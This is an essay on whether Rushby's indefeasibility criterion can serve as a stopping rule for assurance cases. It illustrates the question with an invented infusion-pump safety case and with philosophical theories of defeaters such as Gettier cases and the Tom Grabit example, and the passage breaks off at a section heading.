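# Indefeasibility as a stopping criterion for assurance arguments

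## Assurance cases, defeaters and the question of when to stop looking

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough to use. Makers of nuclear protection systems, medical devices and other critical equipment write these cases to satisfy first themselves, and then a regulator or customer, that the system is fit for service. When the property is safety, engineers usually say "safety case". The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as an argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety in a given application and environment. The computer scientist John Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, treats an assurance case as a safety case extended to other properties, such as security.

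Assurance cases date from the 1970s, when safety engineers began to ask for an argument explaining how a system's design and the checks on it combine to make it safe. In the 1990s they began to break that argument into claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recount this history in *Assurance 2.0* as background to their stricter version of the method, which has the same name.

### The parts of a case

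An infusion pump is a machine that delivers fluid, usually a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. Suppose that a manufacturer (invented, like its pump) wants hospitals to use a new model. Its safety team has listed three ways in which the pump could hurt someone, and argues like this:

- Top claim: the pump is safe for giving drugs to adult patients on a hospital ward.
- First subclaim: the design controls over-infusion, meaning too much drug or the right amount too fast.
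- Second subclaim: the design controls air in the line, which could put a bubble into the patient's bloodstream.
- Third subclaim: the design controls the failed alarm, where a fault occurs and no alarm sounds.
- Completeness sideclaim: over-infusion, air in the line and a failed alarm are all the hazards the pump has.

Each of the lower claims needs evidence. The team has flow measurements at many settings for the claim about over-infusion. Technicians tested the air detector by injecting bubbles upstream of it, and tested the alarm by disabling sensors one at a time and listening for it. The evidence for the sideclaim is instead the record of the hazard analysis, the team's systematic search for ways the pump could do harm.

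The move from the four lower claims to the top claim is a reasoning step, and the team has to write down why it holds. A pump is safe if its makers have controlled every hazard it has; these makers have controlled three, and there are no others. Without the claim that there are no other hazards, the conclusion does not follow, however good the bubble detector is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, note that, in logic, a sideclaim is just another premise alongside the subclaims. They set it apart because it states the condition under which the step is valid, and they want people to examine that condition separately.

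The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks real manufacturers for something similar. In its guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), it recommends but does not require that they submit a safety case for a new pump, and that the case include a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete.

For pumps, the manufacturer writes the case and the FDA reviews it, also comparing its arguments with reports about pumps already on the market. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe the general division of labour. Developers have to explore every aspect of the system and its case. Evaluators and certifiers, who decide or recommend whether to deploy, restrict or withhold the system, do not repeat that work. They try to understand why the system should be safe, dig deeply into a few areas, and ideally finish with a "sentencing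 statement" that records how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided. Developers must judge whether enough has been done before they submit the case, and evaluators face the same difficulty before they sign.

### Defeaters

Both groups look for defeaters. A defeater is a statement that, if believed, would make it unjustified to accept a claim or reasoning step. The present argument would then no longer justify calling the pump safe, even if the defeater doesn't show that the pump is dangerous.

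The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, and later writers added a third. Rushby recommends all three as a guide for reviewers.

A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. "If a nurse hangs the pump well above the patient, gravity pulls extra drug through the line" contradicts the subclaim about over-infusion. (The hazard is a real one, and it appears in the FDA's tables.)

An undercutting defeater challenges the inference to a claim but leaves open whether the claim is true. An example is "Nobody on the team asked ward nurses how pumps go wrong, so the list of hazards may have gaps." The pump may still be safe, but showing that the three hazards are controlled is no longer enough to conclude that it is.

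An undermining defeater casts doubt on an input to a step in the argument, such as an item of evidence. An example is "The flow meter was out of calibration during the bench tests."

The boundaries between types of defeater are not rigid. A vague worry about gaps becomes a direct contradiction of the top claim once somebody names a particular hazard that the design does not control, and *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) uses the presence of a hazard as its standard example of a rebutting defeater. Usage also varies. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) use "undercutting" more loosely than Pollock, applying it to any evidence too weak for the confidence a claim requires, including a simple shortage of testing. For someone reviewing a case, the label matters less than challenging the claims, the steps and the evidence separately.

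Many defeaters turn out to be harmless. Rushby's toy example is the argument that Socrates is mortal because all men are. A reviewer objects that not all men are mortal, because he owns a CD called "The Immortal James Brown". The proponent replies that James Brown is dead. If an objection cannot be answered, the developers must change the argument or the system, or knowingly accept the doubt because the risk is small.

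*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares a defeater of an argument to a hazard in a system, and the search for defeaters to hazard analysis. The comparison is apt but slightly worrying, because the pump team has to defend the completeness of its hazard analysis, and a search for doubts about the whole case has the same weakness on a larger scale. The report explains how to represent, record and assess a defeater once it has been raised, but leaves systematic methods of finding defeaters to a separate document.

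### Why the search needs a stopping rule

A search for defeaters does not end by itself, because each answer brings in new evidence or a new assumption that someone can also doubt. If the team recalibrates the flow meter, a reviewer can question the instrument used to calibrate it. After the team interviews ten nurses, a reviewer can still ask whether the findings hold for a nurse who works nights in a hospital with older wiring.

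In practice, many searches stop when time or money runs out. Suppose the pump team has until the end of March. It will stop then whether the pump has three hazards or thirty, so a hospital that learns only that the team ran out of time learns nothing about the pump. The hospital can learn something from the length and quality of the search, since six months of skilled looking that turns up nothing new is more reassuring than an afternoon of it. But someone still has to decide how much searching is enough.

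The people who build an assurance case are also biased towards stopping the search early, because they are trying to support the system and are prone to interpret what they find in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this confirmation bias a natural concern with assurance cases, and note that outside reviewers, the usual remedy, tend to arrive late in the work.

For the most critical systems, running the system until it has gone long enough without failing is not a practical way to decide when to stop, because it would take too long. Bloomfield and Rushby work through the figures for commercial aircraft, where catastrophic failures must be no more frequent than about one in a billion hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the best prediction is that it has roughly an even chance of surviving another *n*. Supporting a rate of one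 in a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century. Far less testing is enough when there is already good reason to think the system free of critical faults, but the assurance case has to supply that reason, so developers still have to decide when the case is finished.

A checklist gives developers a clearer stopping point than an assurance case does. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical class of software, and a developer who has met all 71 is done. According to Rushby, no civil aircraft has suffered a catastrophic failure condition attributed to software assured to that level. But the stopping point is only as good as the list of objectives, and confidence in the list comes from long experience with similar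 systems. Assurance cases give developers more freedom to choose their own methods and arguments, which is much of their appeal for new kinds of system, but developers who use that freedom no longer have a fixed list to complete.

Another possible criterion is to stop when no recorded doubt remains open. In Assurance 2.0, an argument does not count as closed while any defeater remains uninvestigated, so Bloomfield and colleagues have a definite test of whether known doubts are settled. This test cannot be sufficient by itself, because a team that has raised no doubts has none open, and which doubts are recorded depends on who was looking and how hard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems, sets a higher bar by treating a safety case as incomplete until "ALL potential defeaters" have been dismissed or accepted as residual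 doubts. This is the right requirement, but "potential" includes defeaters that nobody has thought of, and the requirement does not indicate how anyone would know that none were left.

Searching for too long can also do harm. Rushby concedes that a demanding standard can lead to arguments bloated with material included "just in case", and can encourage reviewers to raise far-fetched objections. Excessive caution can also lead people to reject a good system. If the new pump is safer than the one already on the ward, each month of needless doubt keeps patients on the less safe pump. A useful rule therefore also has to define when people may stop looking.

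### The proposal

Rushby proposes that work on a case may stop when no credible doubt still unconsidered could change the decision the case supports. He adapted this indefeasibility criterion from philosophers' theories of what separates knowledge from a belief that happens to be true. He presented it at a workshop in Japan in November 2016, and the paper appeared in July 2020. In the same year, he and Bloomfield made indefeasibility the standard of justification in Assurance 2.0. In their 2024 account of confidence, they call it the "stopping condition" for both development and assessment. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) adds a way to calculate probabilities for a case, but keeps indefeasibility, together with examination by challenge and reply, as the primary basis for evaluating one.

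Under the indefeasibility criterion, a team may knowingly leave some doubts unresolved if it has judged that they would not change the decision. But the team must keep looking as long as a doubt that nobody has considered could still turn a "yes" into a "no".

The pump team has now controlled its three hazards and answered every objection on file, but the rule does not yet allow it to stop. The FDA tables include blocked lines, contamination and electrical faults, none of which is on the team's list. A blocked line can leave a patient without a drug that keeps them alive. Anyone who reads the guidance can see that the completeness sideclaim is false, and the team can add the missing hazards, control them and revise its case.

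The question of when to stop then comes up again, and this time there may be no published table that settles it. The FDA offers its tables as examples and tells manufacturers to look for additional hazards in their own designs. Rushby himself asks how anyone can know that they have thought of all the "unknown unknowns". A case with no important doubt left to find can look the same on paper as a case whose important doubt has occurred to nobody. For indefeasibility to work as a stopping criterion, the team, or the reviewer who must sign after it, needs something to examine that distinguishes the two.

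## The defeasibility theory of knowledge and what assurance took from it

The word "indefeasible" came to assurance from a debate about what knowledge is. The usual starting point is that knowledge is justified true belief. A nurse knows that a pump is safe if it is safe, she believes it is, and she has good reason to believe it. This definition excludes lucky guesses, which have no reason behind them, and well-supported mistakes, which are false.

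In 1912 Bertrand Russell described a case that does not fit the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In Rushby's retelling, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so she would have been wrong if she had walked past ten minutes later. Her belief is true and she has an ordinary reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say that she knows the time.

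Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, turned cases like this into a general argument. He assumed that a person can have good reason to believe something false, and that a person with good reason to believe something also has good reason to believe whatever they correctly deduce from it. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he does not know it, because he based it on a count of Jones's coins and not his own.

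Rushby describes the pattern as bad luck followed by good luck, and an assurance case can fit it too. Suppose the pump team's flow meter was out of calibration during the bench tests, but the pump delivers the right dose anyway. The team is right about the dose, but not because of the tests.

Ruling out reasoning from false premises is one possible repair, since Smith relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job, but it does not go far enough. *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You?* (Barker, 1976) discusses a man who sees Jones's valid title to a Ford and concludes that Jones owns a Ford. A bomb has recently destroyed that car, but Jones has since won another Ford in a raffle. The man doesn't know about the bomb, but it is hard to find a false premise that he used.

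### A justification that no truth would undo

In 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that knowledge requires a justification that the facts would not undo. The title of their paper, "Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief", is close to being the whole theory. Hauptli (2013), in his *Lecture Supplement* on the paper, sets out its definitions in order. A person knows a statement *h* on the basis of evidence when:

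1. *h* is true;
2. the person believes *h*;
3. some statement *p* completely justifies the person in believing *h*, and no other statement defeats this justification.

(Lehrer and Paxson also allow for "basic" knowledge, which rests on no further statement, but do not commit themselves to there being any. An assurance case is all about the kind that rests on evidence.)

Lehrer and Paxson initially say that a statement *q* defeats the justification *p* gives for believing *h* when *q* is true, and *p* and *q* together no longer completely justify belief in *h*. For Alice, *p* is "the clock reads two" and *q* is "the clock has stopped". Together, these give her no reason to think that it is two o'clock. A defeater in an assurance case, by contrast, need not be true.

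Hauptli reports the philosopher Ralph Baergen's objection that the word "completely" is unclear because justification comes in degrees. If complete justification is the highest possible degree, hardly anyone ever has it, and if it is something less, the theory needs to specify how much less. Rushby avoids this difficulty by separating two ways an assurance case can fail. People judge whether the evidence is too weak by weighing it against a threshold they set. Indefeasibility deals with things that are wrong or missing, like the stopped clock.

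Peter Klein published a similar definition in 1971, and Williams (2016) quotes it in full in *Still a New Problem for Defeasibility*. Klein's first three conditions are truth, belief and justification. His fourth is that there is no true statement that would end the person's justification for her belief if she became justified in believing that statement. That condition covers every truth, including those on which she has no opinion.

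### Tom Grabit and his mother

Both Klein's definition and Lehrer and Paxson's initial one are too strict, and Lehrer and Paxson showed why with an example of a library theft. A professor sees a student he knows well, Tom Grabit, take a book from the library and hide it under his coat. He believes that Tom stole the book, and Tom did. The professor doesn't know that Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away that day and that his identical twin John was in the library. He also doesn't know that Mrs Grabit is a pathological liar and made John up.

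The professor surely knows that Tom stole the book. He saw Tom do it in plain view, Tom has no twin, and a lie told elsewhere by someone the professor has never thought about should make no difference. Yet Mrs Grabit did make this statement, and if the professor learned of it and nothing else, he could no longer be sure whom he had seen. Her statement therefore counts as a defeater, so under the defeasibility theory he does not know that Tom stole the book.

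Mrs Grabit's statement is a misleading defeater, a true statement that would undermine a justified belief only because some further truth is missing. Marshall Swain remarked in 1974, about definitions like Klein's, that a person can learn something true, and so come closer to having all the facts, yet end up worse placed to judge. A theory of knowledge has to discount such defeaters while still counting the stopped clock as a genuine one. Philosophers have found several ways to do this.

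Lehrer and Paxson restrict defeaters to truths that the person is completely justified in believing false. They contrast Tom's case with that of Mr Nogot, a student. His teacher has excellent evidence that he owns a Ford and infers that someone in the class owns one. Nogot owns no Ford, though another student does. The teacher is completely justified in believing the statement "Nogot owns no Ford" false, but it is true, so it defeats the teacher's justification. The professor in the library has never considered whether Mrs Grabit kept quiet and has no grounds for believing that she did, so her statement does not defeat his justification.

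Lehrer and Paxson then had to add another clause to close a loophole. Suppose the professor has good but misleading evidence that he was born in Miami. The statement "I was not born in Miami, and Mrs Grabit said that Tom was away" is true, but he is completely justified in believing it false because he is justified in rejecting the part about Miami. If he added the statement to his evidence, the part about Mrs Grabit would undermine his justification. Under the added clause, a statement counts as a defeater only if the person is also completely justified in believing false any consequence of it that would undermine the justification by itself. The professor is not completely justified in believing it false that Mrs Grabit said Tom was away, so the combined statement does not count as a defeater.

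This repair is probably the least useful one for an assurance case, because it gives so much weight to what the person already has grounds to reject. The doubts that cause problems for a pump team are the ones it has never considered. If the team has good grounds for its completeness sideclaim, it also has grounds to deny that a fourth hazard exists, so a real fourth hazard would count as a defeater. If the team never argued for completeness, it might have no grounds to deny a fourth hazard, and then the same hazard might not count.

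Klein's later work (1976, 1981) distinguishes misleading defeaters from genuine ones by how they undermine a justification. Mrs Grabit's statement undermines the professor's justification only by supporting the false claim that a twin took the book. With a genuine defeater, every statement in the chain that leads to the loss of justification is true. De Almeida and Fett (2015), in *Defeasibility and Gettierization*, call the truth that starts a chain the initiating defeater, and the statement that finally conflicts with the justification the effective defeater. They argue that in misleading cases the effective defeater is always false.

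Swain, Barker and John Pollock instead keep adding truths, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*. On their view, a genuine defeater is one that no further truth defeats, so knowledge requires that there be no undefeated defeaters. Once the professor learns that Mrs Grabit lies and that John does not exist, her statement stops mattering and his original reason is as good as before. This repair seems to invite a regress, because a further truth may have its own defeater, and so on. Barker avoids tracing each defeater in turn by asking whether the justification would survive if the person learned the whole truth. He writes that someone who is convinced that he knows need not fear the whole truth, though he may well fear parts of it.

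Misleading defeaters also occur in engineering. Suppose a hospital trying out the new pump has filed twelve reports of over-infusion under that pump's model number, but a clerk mistyped the number and all twelve concern an older pump. If the pump team never hears of the reports, then on Klein's later theory or Swain's it can still know that its pump is safe. If it hears of the reports but not of the typing error, it loses its justification until somebody finds the error. The team cannot tell from a troubling report alone whether it is misleading. A team that feels sure of its case is also not entitled to dismiss the reports because they must be misleading, which is the reasoning behind what philosophers call the dogmatism paradox.

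### Later objections

Turri (2012) argues in *In Gettier's wake* that the repair brings back the cases the theory was meant to exclude. In his update of the Mr Nogot case, Dr Lamb's student Linus shows her the title to a Lamborghini and lets her drive it, and she infers that at least one of her students owns a Lamborghini. Linus has borrowed the car from a cousin with the same name and birthday, but another of her students does own one. The fact that Linus owns no Lamborghini defeats Dr Lamb's justification. But the other student's ownership is also a fact, and all the facts together justify the conclusion again. The defeater therefore appears to have a defeater, and Dr Lamb appears to know after all.

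De Almeida and Fett reply that Turri has confused restoring a justification with creating a new one. The truth about Mrs Grabit's lying restores the professor's original reason, which was that he saw Tom take the book. Dr Lamb's original reason was Linus's show of ownership, and nothing could restore it. The truth about the young woman supplies a separate reason, which Dr Lamb does not have. They credit Klein with the distinction, but Barker had also required in 1976 that the person be able to go on believing "solely on the same basis as before".

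The reply seems right, and it applies to assurance too. Suppose the pump team's flow tests were worthless, but a mechanical stop turns out to make over-infusion impossible. The pump was safe all along, but the old argument was still bad, and somebody has to write a new one based on the mechanical stop.

Richard Feldman objects that the thought experiment can make an irrelevant truth look like a defeater. In his example, Smith knows that his radio is off. Unknown to him, a station is playing a certain Neil Diamond song, a fact he could have learned only by having the radio on. So if he had been justified in believing that the song was playing, he would not have been justified in believing that the radio was off. Yet the song has no bearing on whether he knows that the radio is off. De Almeida and Fett answer that the test is to add the truth about the song to what Smith believes now and hold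 everything else fixed, without imagining how he would have found out.

De Almeida and Fett's reply to Richard Foley is less satisfying, at least for anyone who has to apply the theory. In Foley's example, Loretta has worked out correctly that she owes $500 in tax. Her accountant has checked the return and found nothing wrong, but because of a typing error, his letter to her says that it contains errors. She hasn't opened the letter. Does she know what she owes? Foley adds details that make the answer less clear, and asks what the genuine defeater would be. De Almeida and Fett accept that people may reasonably disagree. They follow Klein, who held that when enough normally reliable sources deny something, their denial can be a genuine defeater even though it is mistaken. They count this flexibility in the theory's favour, because people's judgements about knowledge are unclear in the same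 cases. Paulson (2023), in *First-Class and Coach-Class Knowledge*, works with intermediate cases, in which a person's reasons are undefeated only with certain qualifications. A theory of the word "know" can be vague where the word itself is vague, but an evaluator still has to decide whether to sign.

### Meeting the condition without being able to tell

Williams's objection bears on how assurance uses the theory. Klein had foreseen a version of it in 1971, which was that by his definition nobody could ever know that she knows something, because she could never know that the fourth condition held. He answered by applying the definition again, to her belief that she knows. There might well be no defeater of her justification for that belief, and then she would know that she knows. Williams thinks this misses the point, because the worry was whether she could find out that her original justification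 has no defeater, and Klein's answer doesn't address that.

Williams then gives his own argument, first published in 2015. If having no defeater is part of what knowledge is, then to know that you know something, you must know that there is no defeater. This means knowing, of every truth, that believing it would not undermine your reasons. For a belief that comes from experience, such as that there is a computer screen in front of you, you cannot establish this by reflection alone, because the possible threats are too various to foresee: a trick of the light, a realistic model of a screen, a tendency to hallucinate near electrical equipment. The only other way is to check every truth, which nobody can do. (The argument does not apply to arithmetic, because reflection can show that no truth would undermine "2 + 2 = 4".) Since people obviously do sometimes know that they know things, Williams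 concludes that the theory is false.

Rodrigo Borges replied that someone looking at a screen can realise on reflection that this is a normal case of perception, and therefore that no such thing is happening. Williams answers that you cannot tell a screen from a good model of one by reflection, and that you must already know the screen is there to realise that the case is normal.

Williams's list of ways to find out may be too short. People accept many general claims from a well-chosen sample or a long record, without checking every instance, and "nothing out there undermines this" might be one of them. Williams allows that past experience can give someone grounds for trusting her eyes now. But such grounds are further evidence, which is itself open to doubt, and someone has to collect it, because meeting Klein's condition does not provide it.

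Barker illustrates this with a second version of the Grabit story. The professor sees exactly what he saw before, and Tom is again the thief, but this time Tom really does have an identical twin, who was in another part of the library. Barker concludes that the professor does not know that Tom stole the book, because if he learned about the twin, he could not go on believing it on the strength of what he saw. In the original story he does know, even though what he saw, remembered and could have worked out on the spot is the same in both versions.

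In all these theories, defeat depends on what is true, whether or not anyone has found it out. Barker holds that for a person to know something, the things she takes for granted need only be true. Whether she has good reason to believe them affects whether she knows that she knows. This is a reasonable way to describe knowledge from outside, in stories where the author has settled all the facts. None of these philosophers was offering a rule for when to end an inquiry. To use their definitions to decide whether he could stop asking questions, the professor would first have to know that there was no twin.

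### What Rushby changed

Rushby recognizes that the theory is inadequate as it stands. After telling the Grabit story and noting the threat of a regress, he writes that he prefers "to part company with epistemology", and then makes two changes.

Rushby drops the requirement of truth and keeps justification. He says that only the omniscient know the truth, and that the best people can manage is a well-justified belief. An evaluator can check that the pump is safe only by examining the evidence and argument for its safety, so a separate requirement of truth would give her nothing more to do. Rushby adds that badly justified beliefs that turn out to be true are of no interest in assurance, and he takes most Gettier cases to be about such beliefs. For example, a stopped clock needs replacing even if it happens to show the right time.

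Dropping the truth requirement does not by itself allow a case to meet the standard when the system is dangerous. If the pump is unsafe, then "the pump is unsafe" is a true statement, and anyone who became justified in believing it would stop being justified in believing the opposite. So no false belief can meet Klein's fourth condition, and his separate requirement of truth is redundant. Some formal accounts of stable belief have the same feature. Rushby could have dropped the truth requirement without weakening the standard if he had kept the philosophers' condition on defeaters.

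Rushby writes that a belief is indefeasibly justified when there is no new information that would make us retract it "(or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any)". The parenthesis weakens the definition by replacing a condition about the world with one about the people judging the case. Pollock had kept the two apart. In his definitions, which an appendix to a series of Gifford Lectures discusses, a person is subjectively justified when she has an argument that is ultimately undefeated, and objectively justified when it is undefeated relative to the set of all truths. Rushby draws on the appeal of the objective notion but, for practical purposes, settles for something much nearer the subjective one.

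He gains a condition that people can try to apply. The team would have to be omniscient, or at least answer Williams, to know that no truth anywhere would undermine the case for the pump. But it can find out whether it can think of any further objection simply by trying. The members can honestly report that they have tried, and somebody else can try after them.

But a condition about what people can imagine depends on who they are. In Rushby's diagnosis, Alice never considered that the clock might be faulty. If it has never occurred to her that clocks stop, and she can think of nothing else that would change her view, then on a literal reading she meets the condition. If two pump teams have the same evidence, the one with less imagination may stop first. In his slides *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, Rushby gives the definition with its parenthesis and then borrows Barker's slogan that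 with an indefeasibly justified belief, "what you don't know can't hurt you!" The slogan holds for Barker's condition, which covers every truth, but not for a condition about what we can imagine, because a hazard that nobody imagined can still hurt a patient.

Rushby also appeals to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who explained truth as the opinion that belief would tend towards if investigation never ended. Others have paraphrased this as what inquiry would never defeat, however far it went. Russell objected that Peirce had confused what is true with how people come to believe it. Rushby finds the idea interesting for that reason, and thinks it significant that Peirce and the later theorists of knowledge arrived at indefeasibility independently.

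Peirce helps explain why dropping the truth condition looks harmless. If truth is what no amount of inquiry would overturn, then a belief that no inquiry would overturn is true, and a separate truth condition adds nothing. But Peirce means inquiry without end, and a stopping rule is for people who are about to stop. They may be unable to imagine any further objection and still think of one a few days later. So the convergence that Rushby finds supports the strong condition, which he has just called unrealistic, but not the weaker one in his parenthesis.

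Rushby's better defence of the weaker condition is that it obliges people to argue that they have thought of everything, and an honest attempt at that will turn up doubts that a less demanding standard would let them ignore. In the slides, he applies this to self-driving cars. He says existing assurance methods rely on a system and surroundings so predictable that enough work yields nearly omniscient knowledge of how the system can behave. A vision system that uses machine learning, on a road full of other drivers, is not that predictable. He considers giving up indefeasibility for such systems but prefers to keep it, because it obliges people to try to think of everything.

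On that defence, "we cannot imagine any" must follow a serious effort by people equipped to make it. A pump team that has never spoken to a ward nurse could truthfully say that it cannot imagine another hazard, but Rushby would surely not let the team stop there. His phrase does not specify who must do the imagining or how hard they must try.

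## Stating the criterion precisely enough to apply

Bloomfield and Rushby still used Rushby's phrase "we cannot imagine any" in the definition in their June 2020 manifesto for Assurance 2.0. The next version refers to "credible doubts" instead, and they have reworded the criterion again since. A team that took the wordings literally would stop at different times depending on which one it used, and under one or two of them it would never stop, though Bloomfield and Rushby may have meant the changes as matters of style.

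The oldest wording in the table comes from Rushby's 2016 summer-school lectures, *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017). It requires that there be no new evidence that would change our belief, or none that we can imagine.

| Text | Which doubts count | What they must not change | What has to be the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushby, lectures, 2016 | any new evidence | "our belief" (in the abstract, "our assessment") | there is none, or we can imagine none |
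| Rushby, paper revised in 2019, published in 2020 | any new information | "our evaluation"; later, "our belief in the case" | there is none, or we can imagine none |
| Bloomfield and Rushby, manifesto, June 2020 | any new information | "our evaluation" | there is none, or we can imagine none |
| Bloomfield and Rushby, manifesto, next version | credible doubts | "the conclusion" | we are sure that none remain |
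| Bloomfield and Rushby, report on confidence, June 2022 | credible doubts | "the decision" to deploy | we are confident that none remain |
| Bloomfield and Rushby, paper on confidence, 2024 | credible doubts | "the decision"; later, "the judgment" | we are confident that none remain |
| Bloomfield and Rushby, report on probabilities, December 2025 | credible new information | "the assessment" | there is none |

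The 2024 definition has lasted best. When Bloomfield and Rushby revised that paper in August 2025, they stopped recommending its methods of calculating probabilities for general use but kept its definition of indefeasibility word for word. Usage still varied in 2024, however. In May, Bloomfield and colleagues required that no overlooked doubt could change the judgement that the top claim is true, whereas a report by Bloomfield and Rushby, revised the same month, required that none could change the decision to deploy.

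### The condition as a formula

Let *E* stand for everything in the pump's case, and decision(*E*) for what a reviewer would decide on the strength of it: to put the pump into use, restrict it or withhold it. Let *D* be a set of doubts that nobody has yet considered. The criterion is then:

> decision(*E* and *d*) = decision(*E*), for every *d* in *D*.

Here "*E* and *d*" describes a reviewer who has come to believe *d*, not one who has only heard someone raise it. In Assurance 2.0, an uninvestigated doubt keeps an argument open, so if hearing a doubt were enough, any new doubt, however silly, would hold up the decision and no case would pass.

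The wordings in the table differ in what they include in *D*, whether they hold the decision or something else fixed, and whether the equation must be true or people need only be confident that it is true.

### Which doubts count

If *D* contains every truth that nobody has considered, the formula is close to Klein's condition for knowledge and has the same drawbacks. Nobody can list the members of *D*, and a misleading defeater, such as the twelve misfiled reports of over-infusion, would make a good case fail.

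If *D* instead contains only the doubts that the team can imagine, a conscientious team will write down and consider each of them, leaving *D* empty. The equation then holds whatever the pump is like, because there are no doubts in *D* to test it against. This shows only that the team dealt with its own list, which it had to do anyway to close the argument. Expanding *D* to include whatever the team would imagine if it tried harder still leaves open how hard it must try.

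The word "credible" avoids both problems if somebody can define it. Rushby gives a hint when he writes that an indefeasible case anticipates all credible objections its reviewers might raise, which includes objections that the reviewers could think of but the authors could not. He also argues that as a case nears completion, the team can dismiss nuisance objections quickly, because they have either been raised before or can be answered in the same way as earlier ones. That seems right for objections that resemble earlier ones, but somebody still has to judge whether an unfamiliar objection is credible.

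The word "credible" is also ambiguous, because a doubt may be credible in the sense that it is probably true or in the sense that the event it describes is likely to happen. "A lightning strike on the hospital would reset the pump" might well be true even though lightning might strike the hospital only once in fifty years. Aviation regulators make the cut-off for rare events depend on the harm. In Rushby's account of the American rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the life of all aircraft of the type. A less severe failure, one that leaves the crew unable to do its job reliably, may occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet. A reviewer of pumps could likewise count even a very rare event if it would kill a patient.

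Rushby's distinction between weak evidence and a flawed or incomplete case also keeps a large class of doubts out of *D*. Someone can always object that there should have been more tests, because testing only samples what a system can do. Rushby calls this graduated defeat and leaves it to the threshold for evidence. The criterion has to eliminate only what he calls "noetic" defeat, which removes the evidence's whole basis. If the pump team ran four hundred flow tests, the objection that it should have run five hundred is graduated, but the discovery that it ran all four hundred on a prototype with a different valve is noetic and belongs in *D*.

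The formula covers doubts one at a time, which is a mistake if two doubts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the team believes that the pump's battery lasts six hours and that power cuts on the ward last less than one hour. A four-hour battery would still be enough for such short cuts, and a six-hour battery would be enough even for a five-hour cut. But if the battery lasts four hours and a power cut lasts five, the pump stops while the patient still needs it. The formula therefore needs to cover combinations of doubts too. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly require a completeness sideclaim about hazards to cover them both individually and in combination.

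### A stable claim and a stable decision

A decision can still be right after the team has stopped believing the top claim. Suppose the pump's alarm turns out to be too quiet for the noisiest adult wards. The team can no longer claim that the pump is safe for adult patients on a hospital ward, because on some wards it isn't. But if the hospital's current pump has an equally quiet alarm and a worse air detector, the hospital may still be right to buy the new one.

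The reverse can also happen. If the only company that makes the pump's tubing is about to close, the hospital will probably not buy the pump, even though the reasons to think it safe are as strong as before. The news about the tubing is not a defeater on the usual definition, because it casts no doubt on any claim or reasoning step. Once *D* contains only defeaters, a stable decision is usually the easier requirement to meet, because few of the doubts that weaken a claim weaken it enough to change what anyone should do.

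That makes it attractive to hold the decision fixed, since a regulator must decide without waiting for every claim to be perfect. But a decision depends on the alternatives. If the manufacturer of the old pump fixes its air detector, the quiet alarm on the new pump may start to matter, even though nothing in the new pump's case has changed. A regulator and a hospital with different alternatives could also disagree about whether the same case is indefeasible, and both be right.

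Whether a doubt changes the decision also depends on how finely the reviewer distinguishes decisions. Suppose a doubt would lead her to approve the pump with an extra warning in the instructions. This changes her decision if "yes, with restrictions" is a separate option, but not if her only options are "yes" and "no".

The word "assessment" in the December 2025 report is hard to take literally, because the report is about calculating confidence as a probability, and almost any relevant information changes a probability slightly. One more successful flow test might raise the figure for the pump from 0.970 to 0.971. If the assessment were that figure, no case would ever be indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby presumably mean the yes-or-no verdict that the argument is sound. They say indefeasible assurance does not amount to certainty. Some uncertainty will always remain about the world, such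 as how many sensors will fail on a mission, and some about whether the evidence is conclusive. People therefore set a threshold that balances confidence against cost. Because the verdict depends on that threshold, it can stay the same when the probability changes.

### Being stable and being confident of it

Rushby's early wording treats two conditions as one. In the 2020 paper, we must be "so sure" that we have attended to every objection "that there is no" new information that would change our evaluation. But how sure we are has no effect on what information exists. Alice could be entirely sure about her clock even if there were information that would change her mind.

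From the manifesto's next version onwards, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly ask people to be sure, or confident, that no such doubt remains. A team can meet that condition even when the equation is false, because its confidence may be misplaced. But a reviewer can check whether the team is confident and ask why. The December 2025 wording drops confidence again and requires that no credible new information would change the assessment. Read strictly, this is again a condition on what there is to learn, and no reviewer could confirm it directly.

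Asking whether a team is confident is also better than asking what it can imagine, because a condition on confidence takes account of evidence for doubts the team cannot describe. Suppose each of the last three reviews of the pump found a hazard that nobody on the team had thought of. The team may be unable to imagine another, but it should not be confident that there isn't one, because its record suggests there is.

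How confident the team must be is a separate question. In his lectures, Rushby accepted that people might search for defeaters more or less rigorously depending on the risk, but he did not see how to measure this. He recommended justifying indefeasibility "as rigorously as feasible". Bloomfield and Rushby later took justified confidence to require near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Questioning a team about its understanding is more useful than asking whether it feels sure, but a reviewer must still decide how close to complete that understanding needs to be.

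### Doubts that may exist

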